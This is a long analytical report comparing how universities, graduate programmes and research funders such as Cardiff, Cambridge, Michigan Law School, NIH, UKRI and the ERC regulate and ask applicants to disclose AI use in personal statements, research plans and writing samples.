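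The idea of short questions also predates most of the concern about chatbots. HEPI's *Reforming the UCAS personal statement* (2022) argued for them in the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and UCAS had been consulting on wider reforms since 2021. *Universities* (Daby, 2025), an education minister's written answer to Parliament, mentions UCAS's guidance against writing statements with AI and then its plans for reform as a separate point.

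The new format probably does little to discourage AI use, since a chatbot can answer three questions as easily as it can write one essay. In *Personal Statements*, Jenkins, who directs careers guidance at an English school, calls the reform "only a presentational change". She values the statement mainly for what it does for the student. One of her students drafted a statement for history, realised that most of it was about politics, and changed his application. Many students also tell UCAS that writing the statement helps them confirm their choice of course. An applicant who lets a chatbot draft the statement may lose this benefit, and disclosing the chatbot's help would not restore it.

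### Cardiff's policy, clause by clause

*Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Admissions Process*, which Cardiff University in Wales updated in January 2026, requires every part of an application to reflect the applicant's own thoughts, ideas and ability. It also sets separate rules for six parts.

| Part of the application | AI use Cardiff accepts | Limits and warnings | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
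| Personal statement | Generating ideas, proofreading | Caution about having AI create the whole statement | Not required |
| Reference | No specific use listed | Referees should use "extreme caution" | Not required |
| Portfolio | Generating ideas, proofreading text, enhancing illustrations | AI must not create or select the portfolio | Required where AI is integral to making an illustration |
| Interview | Preparation | No AI during the interview, even for help with English | Applicants confirm that they are not using AI |
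| Research proposal | Depends on the subject and the funder | Applicants should agree any use with a possible supervisor first | Required for AI-generated content |
| CV | Helping to write it, proofreading | Caution about having AI create the whole CV | Not required |

Cardiff's clause on personal statements is milder than UCAS's rule. Cardiff advises caution about a statement written entirely by AI, because it may be impersonal, contain errors and set off plagiarism software. An undergraduate applicant who read only this clause might think such a statement was unwise but allowed, and break the UCAS declaration by submitting it.

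Cardiff does not ask applicants about AI use in their personal statements, but if it detects "significant use", it can flag this for consideration in the admissions decision. It doesn't define "significant" or explain whether a flag leads to a lower assessment, a question to the applicant or a rejection. The only detection software it mentions is for plagiarism.

The policy doesn't provide for applicants to reply to a flag, though Cardiff may in practice ask some of them for an explanation. UCAS promises applicants a chance to respond if an identity check turns up something adverse, and the NeurIPS chairs gave authors a chance to produce their drafts for 123 suspicious papers.

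Cardiff requires a suitable person to provide each reference and wants to be able to check this with them. Such a check would expose an applicant who wrote their own reference, but not a teacher who had a chatbot write one from a list of grades. Cardiff asks referees to be cautious about using AI but not to disclose it, although a reference, like an opinion article in a medical journal, is useful largely because it gives a particular person's judgement.

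The rules for portfolios are closest to those in publishing. Applicants must credit images they made with AI and add a "critical justification of methods", which is more than Elsevier asks of authors who declare help with writing. Applicants for research degrees must acknowledge AI-generated content in their proposals, much as authors do in papers. Cardiff also expects them to discuss their use of AI with a possible supervisor beforehand, whereas no journal rule covered so far requires authors to agree their AI use with an editor before they submit.

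Cardiff is strictest about interviews. Interviewers ask applicants to confirm that they are not using AI, and Cardiff will withdraw an offer if it later finds that the applicant used it. For CVs, applicants must be able to prove and discuss everything they include, and false information leads to rejection or a withdrawn offer, whether a person or AI wrote it.

### When AI use affects a visa

International students who need a student visa must first get a Confirmation of Acceptance for Studies (CAS), an electronic record issued by the university that has offered them a place. If Cardiff finds significant AI use, it can take this into account when judging whether an international applicant has a "genuine and well researched intention" to study the course. It may refuse to issue a CAS on this basis.

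A statement written by a chatbot is poor evidence that the applicant has researched the course, but it is also weak evidence that they don't intend to study, because an applicant with serious plans might use AI to make up for limited English. A short conversation about the course would distinguish these cases better than the text, but the policy does not require one before Cardiff refuses a CAS.

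The penalty also depends on nationality. If a Welsh applicant and a Nigerian applicant submit equally AI-written statements, both may lose their place at Cardiff, but only the Nigerian can be refused a CAS, which is needed to enter the country as a student. Universities normally issue the CAS after the applicant has accepted an offer, so a refusal may come too late to take up another one. Another university could still issue one, so Cardiff's refusal would not itself keep the applicant out of Britain. UCAS may separately share international applicants' information with the government's visa service for verification.

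Authors can lose a paper, and sometimes a job, over undisclosed AI use, but journals do not decide where they may live or study. In the simple model of a self-interested writer, the visa risk should encourage honesty because it increases the loss from being caught, but Cardiff does not promise to treat AI use more leniently if the applicant admits it. An international applicant who discloses that a chatbot rewrote the statement may give the university the evidence it needs to refuse a CAS.

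### Two institutions that ask for a declaration

The London College of Contemporary Arts (LCCA)'s *Generative AI Guidance for Applicants 2025-28* (2025), which took effect in October 2025, tells applicants to declare any use of generative AI. This is a lower threshold for disclosure than Elsevier's, which exempts spelling and grammar checks. LCCA allows these checks, but its suggested one-sentence declaration mentions proofreading as well as brainstorming, and states that all the content and ideas are the applicant's own.

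LCCA illustrates the rule with two applicants, Maya and Daniel, who used AI for research and declared it. Maya impressed the assessors with her honesty, and Daniel received an offer. The cases may be invented, but they show what LCCA considers an acceptable declaration. LCCA says that it assesses applications on their merits "regardless of AI usage". Few of the publishers Li examined offered as much reassurance. However, LCCA weakens this reassurance by discouraging AI use throughout the document and warning that its staff "spot it instantly".

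LCCA also requires at least 95% of the application to be the applicant's "authentic work and voice". In a 600-word statement, that leaves 30 words, or about one sentence. Nobody could measure this reliably, and an applicant who accepted a chatbot's corrections throughout a draft might exceed the limit without noticing. LCCA's interviews, where staff ask applicants to discuss their statements, are a better check. LCCA also tells applicants to keep their drafts and make sure they can explain every sentence without notes.

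The University of Cambridge asks postgraduate applicants to declare AI use in only one part of their application, the research proposal. They may use AI appropriately in preparing it and should acknowledge any content it generates. They must not use AI at all to write personal statements or CVs, even to improve their English. Undergraduate applicants may use AI for ideas and research when preparing a personal statement, according to a copy of the university's rules published by Christ's College, Cambridge.

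### One statement under several rules

Universities that receive the same UCAS statement may also have different rules on AI use. The University of Derby's *How to use AI in your personal statement* teaches applicants to write prompts that give the chatbot a goal and a role, as long as the final words are their own. The University of Edinburgh warns that having AI write the statement could be fraud. The University of Birmingham may check any part of an application for AI-generated text and investigate for fraud if AI wrote all or a substantial part of it.

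An applicant who follows Derby's advice carefully should not get into trouble at Edinburgh or Birmingham. It is harder to say what would happen if a chatbot wrote 150 words, a quarter of a statement sent to both Birmingham and Cardiff. Birmingham would have to decide whether that was "substantial" and Cardiff whether it was "significant", and they could reasonably disagree.

Journal authors can avoid this problem because they normally submit a paper to one journal at a time. If the journal rejects it, they can rewrite the disclosure for the next one. UCAS applicants send one statement to up to five universities and cannot change it after submission. Their safest course is to find and read each university's policy and follow the strictest.

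LCCA's suggested sentence takes up only about 100 of the 4,000 characters, but declaring AI use inside the statement creates another difficulty. If an applicant sent the same statement to LCCA and four universities, all five would receive the declaration, including any that had not asked for it and might think less of the applicant. Some might never read it. A former admissions officer at Edinburgh commented under Jenkins's article that he had not read a single personal statement in several years in the job. A university that wants a declaration could ask for it on a separate form after receiving the application, so that only its own staff would see the answer.

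## Research plans and writing samples for graduate study, compared with grant applications

A single graduate application can contain documents with opposite AI rules. The University of Cambridge, for example, allows applicants to use AI in a research proposal if they acknowledge it, but not in a personal statement. The proposal is the document most like a journal paper, and some other doctoral programmes also follow journals in allowing AI use if it is disclosed. Departments tend to be much stricter about writing samples. Research funders, which also choose between competing plans, disagree about whether applicants should have to mention AI at all.

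### Rules for research plans

IUSS, a graduate university in Pavia, Italy, lets applicants to its PhD programmes use AI to prepare a research project, but not as a substitute for their own critical thinking. Its *Declaration of generative AI use in the preparation of Research Projects* (2026) gives the wording that candidates who used AI must include. They name the tool and their reason for using it, and state that they "reviewed and edited the content as needed" and take full responsibility. Elsevier's declaration has the same parts. IUSS's version even uses "take(s)", which looks like a leftover from a template for one or more authors.

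Unlike Elsevier, IUSS does not exempt spelling and grammar checks, so a candidate who asked a chatbot to fix a few verbs would have to declare it. Candidates who used no AI do not need to add a declaration, as with Elsevier.

The White Rose Doctoral Training Partnership, a group of universities in the north of England that funds doctoral students in the social sciences, asks for more detail. Applicants for its scholarships must make sure that any AI use is "declared and clearly explained" on the application form (Powell, 2025, *WRDTP statement on the use of AI*). "I used ChatGPT to improve readability" would probably not be a clear explanation. The form goes only to the partnership, so applicants avoid the difficulty UCAS applicants would have if they put a declaration into a statement that five universities read.

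In Japan, the rules vary but do not involve disclosure. In August 2025, Japan's education ministry advised universities to make their admissions rules on AI consistent with their rules for teaching, and gave examples from unnamed universities. One university tells applicants to think for themselves when they prepare their documents, but says that AI use will not affect their marks. Another does not accept AI-generated research plans as the applicant's own work and bans AI unless the instructions for a particular selection allow it.

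SOKENDAI, a Japanese university that teaches only graduate students, has a milder rule. Its *Regarding the Use of Generative AI in the Entrance Exam Process* (2025) forbids applicants to use AI content "as it is". Applicants who rework a chatbot's draft may therefore be within the rule, though SOKENDAI also expects materials that applicants have created themselves. It does not ask them to disclose how they used AI. The rule is partly meant to prevent "mismatched studies after admission", a concern with no equivalent in publishing. An applicant admitted with a plan they never thought through may spend years on a subject that doesn't suit them.

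### Rules for writing samples

The University of Chicago's philosophy department tells PhD applicants that the writing sample is the "single most important credential" they send, because it is the best direct sign of whether they can do good graduate work. Applicants must write it themselves, in English, according to the university's *PhD Admissions Details*.

The English department at the University of Saskatchewan in Canada bans generative AI from every part of a graduate application. Its *Department of English Policy on Generative AI and Graduate Studies* (2025) covers research and organisation as well as writing. The department's reason is that in its subject "form is indivisible from content" and scholars pay close attention to word choice and sentence structure. It permits the spelling and grammar tools built into Microsoft Word but prohibits Grammarly, which Caltech gives as an example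 of acceptable help.

The same department tells its students to follow the funder's rules when they apply for outside scholarships. It also lets instructors set coursework that involves AI. A master's student there could therefore use AI to write a good paper, with the instructor's approval, but be unable to submit it as a writing sample when applying to the department's doctoral program.

Columbia University's graduate school allows more. Under its *Frequently Asked Questions*, applicants may use AI to correct spelling, punctuation and grammar, but they may not have it develop substantive arguments, and the "ideas, substance, and expression" must be their own. Applicants attest that their documents are authentic, and the school may ask them to help verify this. Penalties for false documents range from rejection to the loss of a degree.

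None of the three departments and schools asks applicants to disclose AI use. The philosopher Patrick Lin proposed this in the comments on *Graduate Admissions in the AI Era*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous. He first suggested a separate statement about AI, which would show a department whether it could supervise the way an applicant works. When another reader objected to the extra effort, he reduced this to a few sentences on how much AI was used in the writing sample, research plan and other documents, following the norm in publishing.

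The objections came from people who deal with admissions. One reader, Anya, expected applicants to write whatever made them sound best, which would reward "the best guessers or liars". Members of her department hold every possible view of AI, so the effect of an honest answer would depend on who was handling admissions that year. Daniel Weltman wanted a plain ban rather than more statements, because someone who relies on AI before starting graduate study may never learn to judge what it produces. Lin's point about supervision is strongest for a research plan, because the department would have to oversee the work it describes. It gives a committee less reason to want a disclosure about a finished seminar paper.

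### Michigan Law School's ban and its exception

The University of Michigan Law School has both banned and required the use of AI. In 2023 it began making applicants certify that they had not used ChatGPT or similar tools to draft their personal statements and essays. ABA Journal's *T14 law school bans ChatGPT on application essays* described this as apparently the first such ban by a law school. Mike Spivey, an admissions consultant, predicted that half of law schools would have some AI policy that year and nearly all would have one the next. But Kaplan found in 2024 that 54% still had none.

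For the 2025–26 season, University of Michigan Law School kept its ban on generative AI but added an optional essay that applicants had to write with it. The question, tenth on a list from which applicants could choose two, asked how much they used generative AI and how much they expected to use it by graduation. According to the school's *JD Admissions Process*, applicants may use Grammarly and ask people for general comments on their other materials, but the school expects that "the applicant wrote all drafts and the final product".

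An applicant who answers the tenth question tells the school how they use AI, in a setting where admitting it does no obvious harm. But the essay is voluntary, so it doesn't show how applicants who skip it use AI. It also measures what a person can get out of a chatbot, which is different from what the personal statement measures.

The exception makes the certification slightly awkward. On the annotated form from the University of Michigan Law School (2025), applicants certify that the "thoughts and words" in their essays are their own and, in a separate sentence, that they used no generative AI except for the tenth question. Read literally, the first sentence rules out the essay the school wanted them to write with AI. The school presumably means the exception to cover both sentences.

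Michigan does not interview applicants to evaluate them, but it requires the writing part of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, which applicants complete on their own computers under supervision. A reader can compare that text with the personal statement, though a timed answer to a set question is bound to be rougher than an essay revised over weeks.

### Funders that restrict AI or ask about it

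The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, restricts AI use without asking applicants to disclose it. Since 25 September 2025, NIH (2025) has not considered applications, or sections of them, to be the applicants' original ideas if they are "substantially developed by AI". Applicants may use AI for "limited aspects", but NIH defines neither phrase. It uses detection software, and if it finds AI after making an award, it may refer the case for a misconduct investigation, suspend the grant or end it. Researchers therefore remain at risk throughout the grant, during which detectors may improve.

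Universities can add their own attestation to a funder's rule. At the University of California, San Francisco, *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* requires lead researchers to certify to the university that no section of an NIH application is substantially developed by AI. The certification does not require them to disclose what they did use AI for.

British funders allow much more. The Research Funders Policy Group, which includes the government funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the Royal Society and the medical charity Wellcome, published its *Funders joint statement* in September 2023 and revised it in June 2026. The statement lets applicants use AI to translate, develop hypotheses and generate an abstract, and describes acknowledging AI output as "best practice". UKRI and Wellcome also set their own rules, which divide AI use by task, as ICLR's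 do.

| Use of AI in the application | UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* | Wellcome's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in our grant application process* |
|---|---|---|
| Translating into English, improving the English, cutting the word count | No disclosure | No disclosure |
| Developing ideas, comparing literature, analysing data, writing code, generating an abstract | Applicants should be open about it | Applicants must declare it on the form |
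| Generating a section or the whole application without human involvement | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Both exempt AI translation, whereas ICLR requires authors to disclose it and Caltech forbids it. A funder reads an application to judge the proposed research, so it loses little when a chemist writes in Polish and has AI translate the application.

UKRI and Wellcome also both promise that a disclosure won't count against the applicant. UKRI states, "This information will not affect the assessment process," and forbids assessors to consider AI use or speculate about it. Li found no publisher that gave its reviewers such an instruction. Wellcome collects the answers only for monitoring.

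If applicants believe these promises, the disclosure penalty should be close to zero, and honesty becomes the better choice even when the chance of being caught is small. Applicants may still doubt that an assessor who sees the declaration can disregard it, and neither policy states whether assessors see it. Neither funder appears to have published how many applicants declare AI use, which would show how much the promises help.

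### Funders that chose not to ask

The European Research Council (ERC), which funds researchers across Europe, requires no disclosure of AI use. ERC (2023) recognised that researchers regularly get help from AI or other people, for instance to generate ideas, search the literature or revise text. Authors keep "full and sole authorship responsibilities" whatever help they had. The ERC kept this position in its latest update, from March 2026.

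Maria Leptin, the ERC's president, argued against banning applicants from using AI in Science|Business' *AI has a place in research, but not in evaluation* (2024). She called a ban "unpoliceable" and pointed out that the ERC does not forbid applicants to search Google or ask a colleague next door. She expected interviews to matter more, because applicants have to be able to explain their work. A funder could reject a ban and still ask for disclosure, as Wellcome does, but a disclosure requirement is just as hard to police.

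The Research Council of Finland's *Artificial intelligence* also does not require applicants to say whether they used AI in drafting, but they must be able to justify the accuracy of what they submit if necessary. This is close to the accountability statement that Staiman proposed for journals.

UKRI is keeping its disclosure rule but adding checks. From October 2026 it is using "in-person verification, such as interviews" for higher-risk awards that need extra assurance. It is also testing whether its staff can reject weak applications before expert review. UKRI asks applicants to disclose AI use and the ERC does not, but both rely on conversation to find out whether researchers understand their own plans.

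Disclosure does not limit the number of applications. NIH reported evidence that AI tools had enabled lead researchers to submit more than 40 applications in a single round, and it now accepts only six per researcher per calendar year. Like ICLR's limit on papers per author, the cap can be enforced without establishing who wrote the text. It will also restrict a few prolific researchers who write every word themselves, although NIH expects the number affected to be small.

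The ERC limits who can reapply based on the quality of their earlier applications. Leptin explains in *ERC Scientific Council readjusts rules for reapplication* that most of these limits will stay the same for 2027. Anyone who applied for one of the main individual grants in 2025 or 2026 and received the lowest score, C, in the first stage cannot apply in 2027. Universities could not easily copy such limits, because most applicants send each university only one application a year, and the increase in applications comes from people applying to more places.

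### What a research plan can still show

A committee reads a research plan mainly for its question, its account of earlier work and its method. An applicant who uses AI for any of these can still be the right person for the project, provided they understand the result. Supervisors often supply much of a doctoral student's topic, particularly in laboratory sciences, so whether the student can develop the idea matters more than who had it.

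Suppose an applicant proposes to study why some nineteenth-century villages kept their common grazing land. An interviewer can ask which archive holds the records, what finding would count against her explanation, and what she would do if half the villages' records were missing. A chatbot could help her prepare for all three questions, but it would help much less with follow-ups to an unexpected answer, unless she had it open during the call. Cambridge forbids AI in interviews, even for help with English, and tells applicants to expect a question about it.

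The interview cannot help applicants who are not shortlisted. Suppose a department can interview 20 of its 200 applicants. Twenty applicants would have written the best plans unaided, but another 30 use a chatbot to produce plans that look just as good. If the committee cannot tell these 50 plans apart, it will on average interview eight of the strong applicants and 12 of the others. Even if the interviewers identify all 12 of the others, the remaining 12 strong applicants will have missed out. The committee can reduce this problem by relying more on grades and references when shortlisting, or by interviewing more people.

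AI use matters more in some parts of a research plan than in others. The committee loses almost no information about an applicant if a chatbot corrected the English. It loses more if a chatbot wrote the literature review, because the list of works no longer shows that the applicant has read them, though the committee could find this out by asking a few questions about where those works disagree. A timetable or budget is weak evidence of ability whether or not the applicant used AI.

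### What a writing sample can still show

A writing sample is supposed to show how the applicant writes and argues. If AI rewrote the sentences, the prose is no longer evidence of the applicant's writing. A committee told that "AI improved the style" knows not to rely on the sample for style, but still cannot see how the applicant wrote the original. The argument may still be the applicant's, and the committee can test that in a conversation.

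Philosophy departments have begun to hold such conversations. In a discussion on Leiter Reports' *Graduate school admissions in the age of AI* (2026), Cian Dorr said that, largely because of concern about AI, his department at New York University had brought back the GRE, a standardised test for graduate applicants, and added video interviews about the writing sample. According to Daily Nous, David Wallace's department at the University of Pittsburgh planned to try the same kind of conversation with shortlisted candidates.

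A reader there called Eric replied that discussing a paper is easier than producing one, and that with a week to study he could talk intelligently about most of Wallace's papers. He is right that a conversation is the easier test. Another reader answered that Eric had presumably deserved his own place at graduate school, so a test he could pass might still pick out the right people. For a philosophy department, a conversation may be enough to catch an applicant who has no grasp of the argument, but it won't identify the best writer on the shortlist.

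A contributor to Leiter Reports described a harder case, in which an applicant has a chatbot write an essay defending their view, notices weak arguments and orders a rewrite. Over several rounds, the applicant's opinion and the essay's conclusion both change. The applicant writes none of the essay but may understand it thoroughly. The contributor proposed inviting finalists to defend their samples for an hour and explain how they came to their views, without asking about AI. Such an applicant might do well, and deserve to, in a subject that values judgement about arguments. In Saskatchewan's English department, though, they would have skipped most of what the sample is meant to test.

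Brian Leiter, who runs the blog, proposed a heavier penalty: automatic expulsion for students found to have written their samples with AI, after a hearing at which they could rebut the evidence. When a reader objected that some AI help is no different from a professor's help in polishing a paper, which nobody punishes, Leiter clarified that he meant chatbots writing significant portions. But expulsion needs good evidence, which a department would rarely have if the student had kept no drafts. A former director of a master's programme also warned that students whose teachers taught them to use AI responsibly may have no sample written without it.

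Departments that want to see unaided prose can have applicants write under supervision, as the LSAT does. But a short timed essay does not show whether someone can sustain an argument over 20 pages or improve it after criticism. The philosopher Madeleine Ransom has tried supervising a longer writing sample. According to Daily Nous, students who plan to apply to graduate school can write a term paper over several meetings with her, showing her their drafts and signing an agreement about AI. They may use it to find sources but not to generate ideas or to write. She can then describe in her reference how they worked through the argument. She admits that this takes a lot of time, and applicants at large universities may not find anyone willing to do it.

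### A published paper as a writing sample

An applicant may also submit a published article, which may already include a disclosure of AI use. The committee will see the disclosure if it is printed in the article, as Elsevier and ICLR require, but not if it was given only on a medical journal's submission form.

Disclosing AI use in an article can make it harder for an honest applicant to submit that article as a writing sample. If the applicant had a chatbot restructure sentences and said so, the article meets Elsevier's rule but breaks Saskatchewan's ban and probably Columbia's requirement that the expression be the applicant's own. The applicant also could not truthfully sign the pledge in SMU's *Policy*, which rules out any AI assistance. A competitor who used AI in the same way but did not disclose it would appear to have a sample written without AI.

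The applicant would do best to send the last draft from before the AI editing, if they kept one, and mention that the published version differs. A department could make this easier by asking for that draft in its instructions. Neither version would show how much of a four-author paper was the applicant's work, which committees in the sciences had to ask about long before ChatGPT.

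## Which reasons for disclosure in journals hold for applicants

Publishers and editors give six main reasons for disclosing AI use in journals. Some apply to applicants much better than others, because journal editors and admissions committees read for different purposes.

| Reason for disclosure in publishing | Personal statement | Research plan | Writing sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone answers for errors | A signature is enough | A signature and an interview are enough | A signature is enough |
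| Others can reproduce the work | Does not apply | Applies only to pilot results | Applies only to empirical work |
| Credit is fair | Applies, but the answer may cost the applicant a place | Applies in part, since supervisors often suggest topics | Applies strongly, but the answer may cost the applicant a place |
| Readers can set their trust | Applies weakly | Applies | Applies strongly |
| The institution learns how people use AI | Applies, but a survey would do | Applies, but a survey would do | Applies, but a survey would do |
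| An honest writer has a record if wrongly accused | Helps light users of AI | Helps light users of AI | Helps light users of AI |

### Errors and reproducibility

Papers often have many authors, and ICMJE expects each one to know which co-authors are responsible for which parts. An application usually has one author, who has signed for all of it, so a disclosure isn't needed to show who is responsible. Errors in an application also do less harm. A wrong date in a personal statement misleads one committee about one person, while a wrong dose in a medical paper can reach patients. Invented references in a research plan are more serious, because a supervisor may rely on them to judge whether the question is new. The applicant is still responsible for them, whether they came from a chatbot or careless notes.

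Yulin Hswen, a JAMA editor on the panel that Yan and colleagues describe, considers detailed reporting of tools, prompts and dates essential for reproducing research. A personal statement contains nothing to reproduce, so this reason applies only to documents in an application that report results, such as a biologist's research plan with pilot data or an economist's thesis chapter that depends on statistical code. A short note on methods inside the document would cover those cases.

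### Credit and trust

Disclosure in a journal keeps authors from taking credit for work they did not do. This matters more in admissions, where places are limited and undeserved credit for one applicant can keep another out. However, an author who thanks someone for polishing the English normally loses nothing by it, while an applicant may, because the credit a reader gives an essay is part of the admissions decision. A university therefore can't ask about AI for the sake of fair credit and also promise that the answers will not count.

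Disclosure can also tell readers where to be careful. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (Ansari, 2026) examines how universities have responded to students' use of AI in assessed work. Ansari had a language model extract information from 41 research sources and 55 policy documents and suggest how to classify them. Working alone, Ansari then reviewed every classification. The paper discloses this and advises readers to check individual values before quoting them.

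Committees could use a disclosure about a research plan in much the same way, since they include specialists who can judge the content. Minge Xie told the editors' panel about a submission that disclosed an AI-generated design and simulation. The submission looked complete, but he could tell from the work itself that it lacked depth.

If an applicant discloses that AI rewrote a writing sample, the committee knows to rely on the argument and not on the style. A personal statement is harder to adjust for. Isley and colleagues found that once ChatGPT was available, applicants' essays improved most in grammar, style and clarity, and less in substance, such as evidence of leadership. A reader who knew that AI had polished an essay could discount the polish, but a reader told only that "AI helped with my essay" would not know what to discount. Mark Glickman, who chaired the panel, made the same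 point about journals, where an editor learns little from a statement that doesn't say what AI was used for.

### Information for the institution and protection for the writer

In its *Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication* (2024), the European Association of Science Editors strongly recommends that journals monitor whether people follow their AI policies and report on it regularly. Universities could also learn from applicants' answers without knowing their names. In a survey by the research organisation foundry10, reported by Education Week (2024), about a third of American students who applied to college in 2023–24 said they had used AI for help with essays. About 6% of all the students had relied on it to write the final drafts.

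A university could also estimate how much AI text there is across all its applicants' essays, as He and Bu did with abstracts. Isley and colleagues cite an estimate of 8–10% for essays sent to one engineering school in the year after ChatGPT's release. Comparing such an estimate with applicants' answers would show roughly how honest the answers were.

Like an author, an honest applicant could point to an earlier disclosure of light AI use if a detector flagged the text. An applicant who used no AI could point only to having answered "no", the answer a cheat would also have given. Saved drafts are better evidence for both honest applicants. Neither a disclosure nor drafts help if a reader gives a suspicious essay a lower score without asking about it.

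### The case for asking applicants

Supporters of a disclosure duty can point out that admissions officers already guess who used AI. Isley and colleagues had five officers at the master's program rate up to 100 essays each, about half of them AI-written according to software. Given one essay of each kind, an officer would find the AI-written one more suspicious about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. About a third of the essays the officers suspected were human-written, according to the software.

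The officers gave lower ratings to essays they suspected AI had written, even after the researchers adjusted for essay quality and whether AI had written them. Some honest writers probably lose marks this way.

There was a similar penalty in real admissions decisions. In the 2023 and 2024 cycles, each AI-written essay was associated with an estimated 1.5 percentage point drop in an applicant's chance of admission, after adjustment for differences between applicants. Applicants who used AI submitted 2.3 such essays on average, for a total drop of about 3.5 points. The admissions office did not screen essays with a detector or systematically punish violations, so readers' suspicions are a plausible cause, although the study cannot rule out other differences between applicants.

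The program already had a stated rule, which might seem fairer than this guesswork. Applicants had to sign that they had not received prohibited help with writing or translation and, since 2023, that they had not used generative AI. In the 2025 cycle, 56% still submitted at least one essay that software classified as mainly AI-written. Readers who see "no AI used" on a form may also keep guessing. Universities could instead tell readers not to speculate, as UKRI tells its assessors, without asking applicants anything.

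A disclosure duty is also milder than a ban. If the software is right, the program's ban led more than half of its applicants to sign something untrue, including 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. David Rettinger, a psychologist at the University of Tulsa quoted in Murray's *Meet your AI applicant*, thinks universities that keep personal statements can either allow AI and request disclosure or secure the assessment, for example by having applicants write in a testing centre.

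If universities required disclosure, applicants could use AI for help with their English and be truthful about it. But if readers marked them down for disclosing, the requirement would in effect be a ban that affects only honest applicants.

The argument that disclosure would prepare applicants for academic practice is weaker. Many universities do ask their students to declare AI use, and Ansari classified 17 of the 55 policy documents as based mainly on disclosure. But Ansari chose the documents, and nearly half were British, so the sample does not show how common such rules are.

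Ansari also tests an opinion piece's claim that such questions produce little useful information and encourage "a culture of confession". The evidence on students is limited but discouraging. At one British business school, 74% of students skipped a mandatory declaration. Those students had teachers who could explain the rule and remind them of it, whereas an application form offers no teaching or feedback.

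### The case against

René Kizilcec, who studies AI and admissions essays at Cornell University, told Murray that universities that can't verify disclosures may penalise honest applicants while others go undetected. The penalty that Isley and colleagues measured came from readers who could only suspect AI use. Readers who knew about it might penalise it more, though they might be more lenient at a university that allowed it.

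A university can avoid this penalty by hiding applicants' answers about AI use until readers have scored the applications. But readers then can't use the answers to decide how far to trust a text or how much credit to give its writer. This matters little for a personal statement, where disclosure would not have helped them much, but it removes most of the benefit of asking about a writing sample.

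Like journals, the university also can't check the answers. Applications contain other claims that readers rarely verify, such as volunteer hours. A direct question should get honest answers from applicants who dislike lying, but nobody knows how many there are. The master's program shows that many applicants will sign a general statement and break it.

The reader also has much more power than the applicant. ICMJE expects authors, peer reviewers and editors to disclose their AI use. Universities usually question only the applicant, even though some universities use AI to read applications. Pioneer Academics, which runs a selective academic program for high school students, reports in *Generative AI and the Transformation of College Admissions* (2026) that Virginia Tech has begun using AI alongside human readers to score short essays. A university that asks about AI could state on the same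 form how it uses AI. Both sides would then disclose their AI use, though the university would still make the decision.

Many applicants to undergraduate courses are 17. The low-income students whom Anderson teaches often learn to use AI without guidance. Such a student may not realise that a writing tool uses AI, and so may give the wrong answer and look dishonest later. A truthful answer can also reveal something private, for example that the applicant has dyslexia and depends on writing software.

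These are good reasons to ask a simple question, exempt accessibility tools and treat a wrong answer as a mistake unless there is evidence of intent. They are weaker reasons not to ask at all, because the same students already sign the Common App's certification.

Finally, a rejected applicant often gets a standard letter and rarely learns the reason, so a right to complain about unfair treatment of a disclosure would be of little use. An author usually receives reviewers' comments and can see whether any mention AI.

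The university could instead compare admission rates for applicants who disclosed AI use with those for similar applicants who did not. Isley and colleagues made this kind of comparison using about 400 pieces of information about each applicant, and the program overhauled its admissions process after seeing their results. A published comparison wouldn't explain any individual rejection, but it would show whether disclosure was reducing applicants' chances of admission.

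### Parents, teachers and paid consultants

Medical journals also expect authors to acknowledge help from people. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, someone who only helped with writing, language editing or proofreading does not qualify as an author, but the authors should acknowledge them. The corresponding author should get their written permission first. Authors also report AI help with writing in the acknowledgments section.

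The Council of Science Editors' *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities* describes journals that want authors to state whether professional writers were paid, and by whom. Others require a medical writer who wrote the first draft to be listed as an author.

Universities seldom ask applicants about human help, although it is common among those admitted to selective colleges. In a 2024 survey by The Harvard Crimson, 26% of the Harvard first-year students who responded had used a private admissions counsellor. In *College Admission and the IEC* (2019), the Independent Educational Consultants Association, a trade body, reports the same percentage for high-achieving American school-leavers. The share among all applicants is probably much lower.

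Independent educational consultants' prices vary widely. *2025 IEC Pricing Survey Results* (2025), by CollegePlannerPro, which sells software to consultants, reports the 2024 fees of 600 of them. They charged an average of $239 an hour and $6,388 per student, enough for about 27 hours at that hourly rate. Most sold packages, and 90% of those who did included essay support in at least some of them. While 84% had taken unpaid clients, only 37% committed to taking them every year.

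*The Business of Getting In* (Chiasson and Rojas-Cessa, 2025) reports prices from a few hundred dollars for essay editing to more than $100,000 per student. Tiffany Huang, a sociologist at Ohio State University, told them there is too little data to say whether consultants change results.

A disclosure rule that covered only AI would treat similar help differently. An applicant who had a free chatbot rework a paragraph would have to disclose it, but one whose parents paid a consultant $6,388 to do the same would not. The reader loses the same information in both cases, because the applicant did not choose the words. Chiasson and Rojas-Cessa also report that admissions readers struggle to tell which applications consultants have shaped.

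A disclosure rule might mainly affect poorer applicants. AdmissionsConsultants' *Why AI Use in Admissions Essays Is Rising* summarises a study of 81,663 applications to a selective American university between 2020 and 2024, which found that AI use rose especially among lower-income applicants and did not improve their results. AdmissionsConsultants has an interest in applicants preferring human advice, but Isley and colleagues also cite the study.

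Chatbots may give less wealthy applicants a style that wealthier ones already have. For *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025), researchers trained software on real applicants' essays and used it to classify chatbot-written ones. Depending on the chatbot, it attributed 74% to 90% of them to applicants with college-educated parents, although only about half of the real applicants had such parents. It also attributed most of them to private-school applicants, although 85% of the real applicants had attended public schools.

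AI still warrants more attention than consultants do. A chatbot costs little or nothing and can draft an essay in seconds, so many more applicants can have one written for them. A consultant can also refuse to write an essay, and a university can question the consultant afterwards. These differences do not justify ignoring sentences written by a consultant.

Duke stopped scoring essays because of consultants as well as AI, according to The Duke Chronicle (2024). Christoph Guttentag, Duke's dean of undergraduate admissions, said the university no longer assumes an essay reflects the student's writing ability.

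More than 20 years earlier, Duke had tried asking applicants about human help. The Dartmouth's *Duke questions applicants on admission essay help* (2002) quotes the question, which began, "We recognize that all good writers seek feedback, advice or editing". Applicants had to say whose advice they had sought, what it was and whether they had followed it. Guttentag, who already ran admissions at Duke, said the aim was to understand how students had written their essays, not to catch plagiarism or discourage help. He sometimes found the answers more revealing than the essays.

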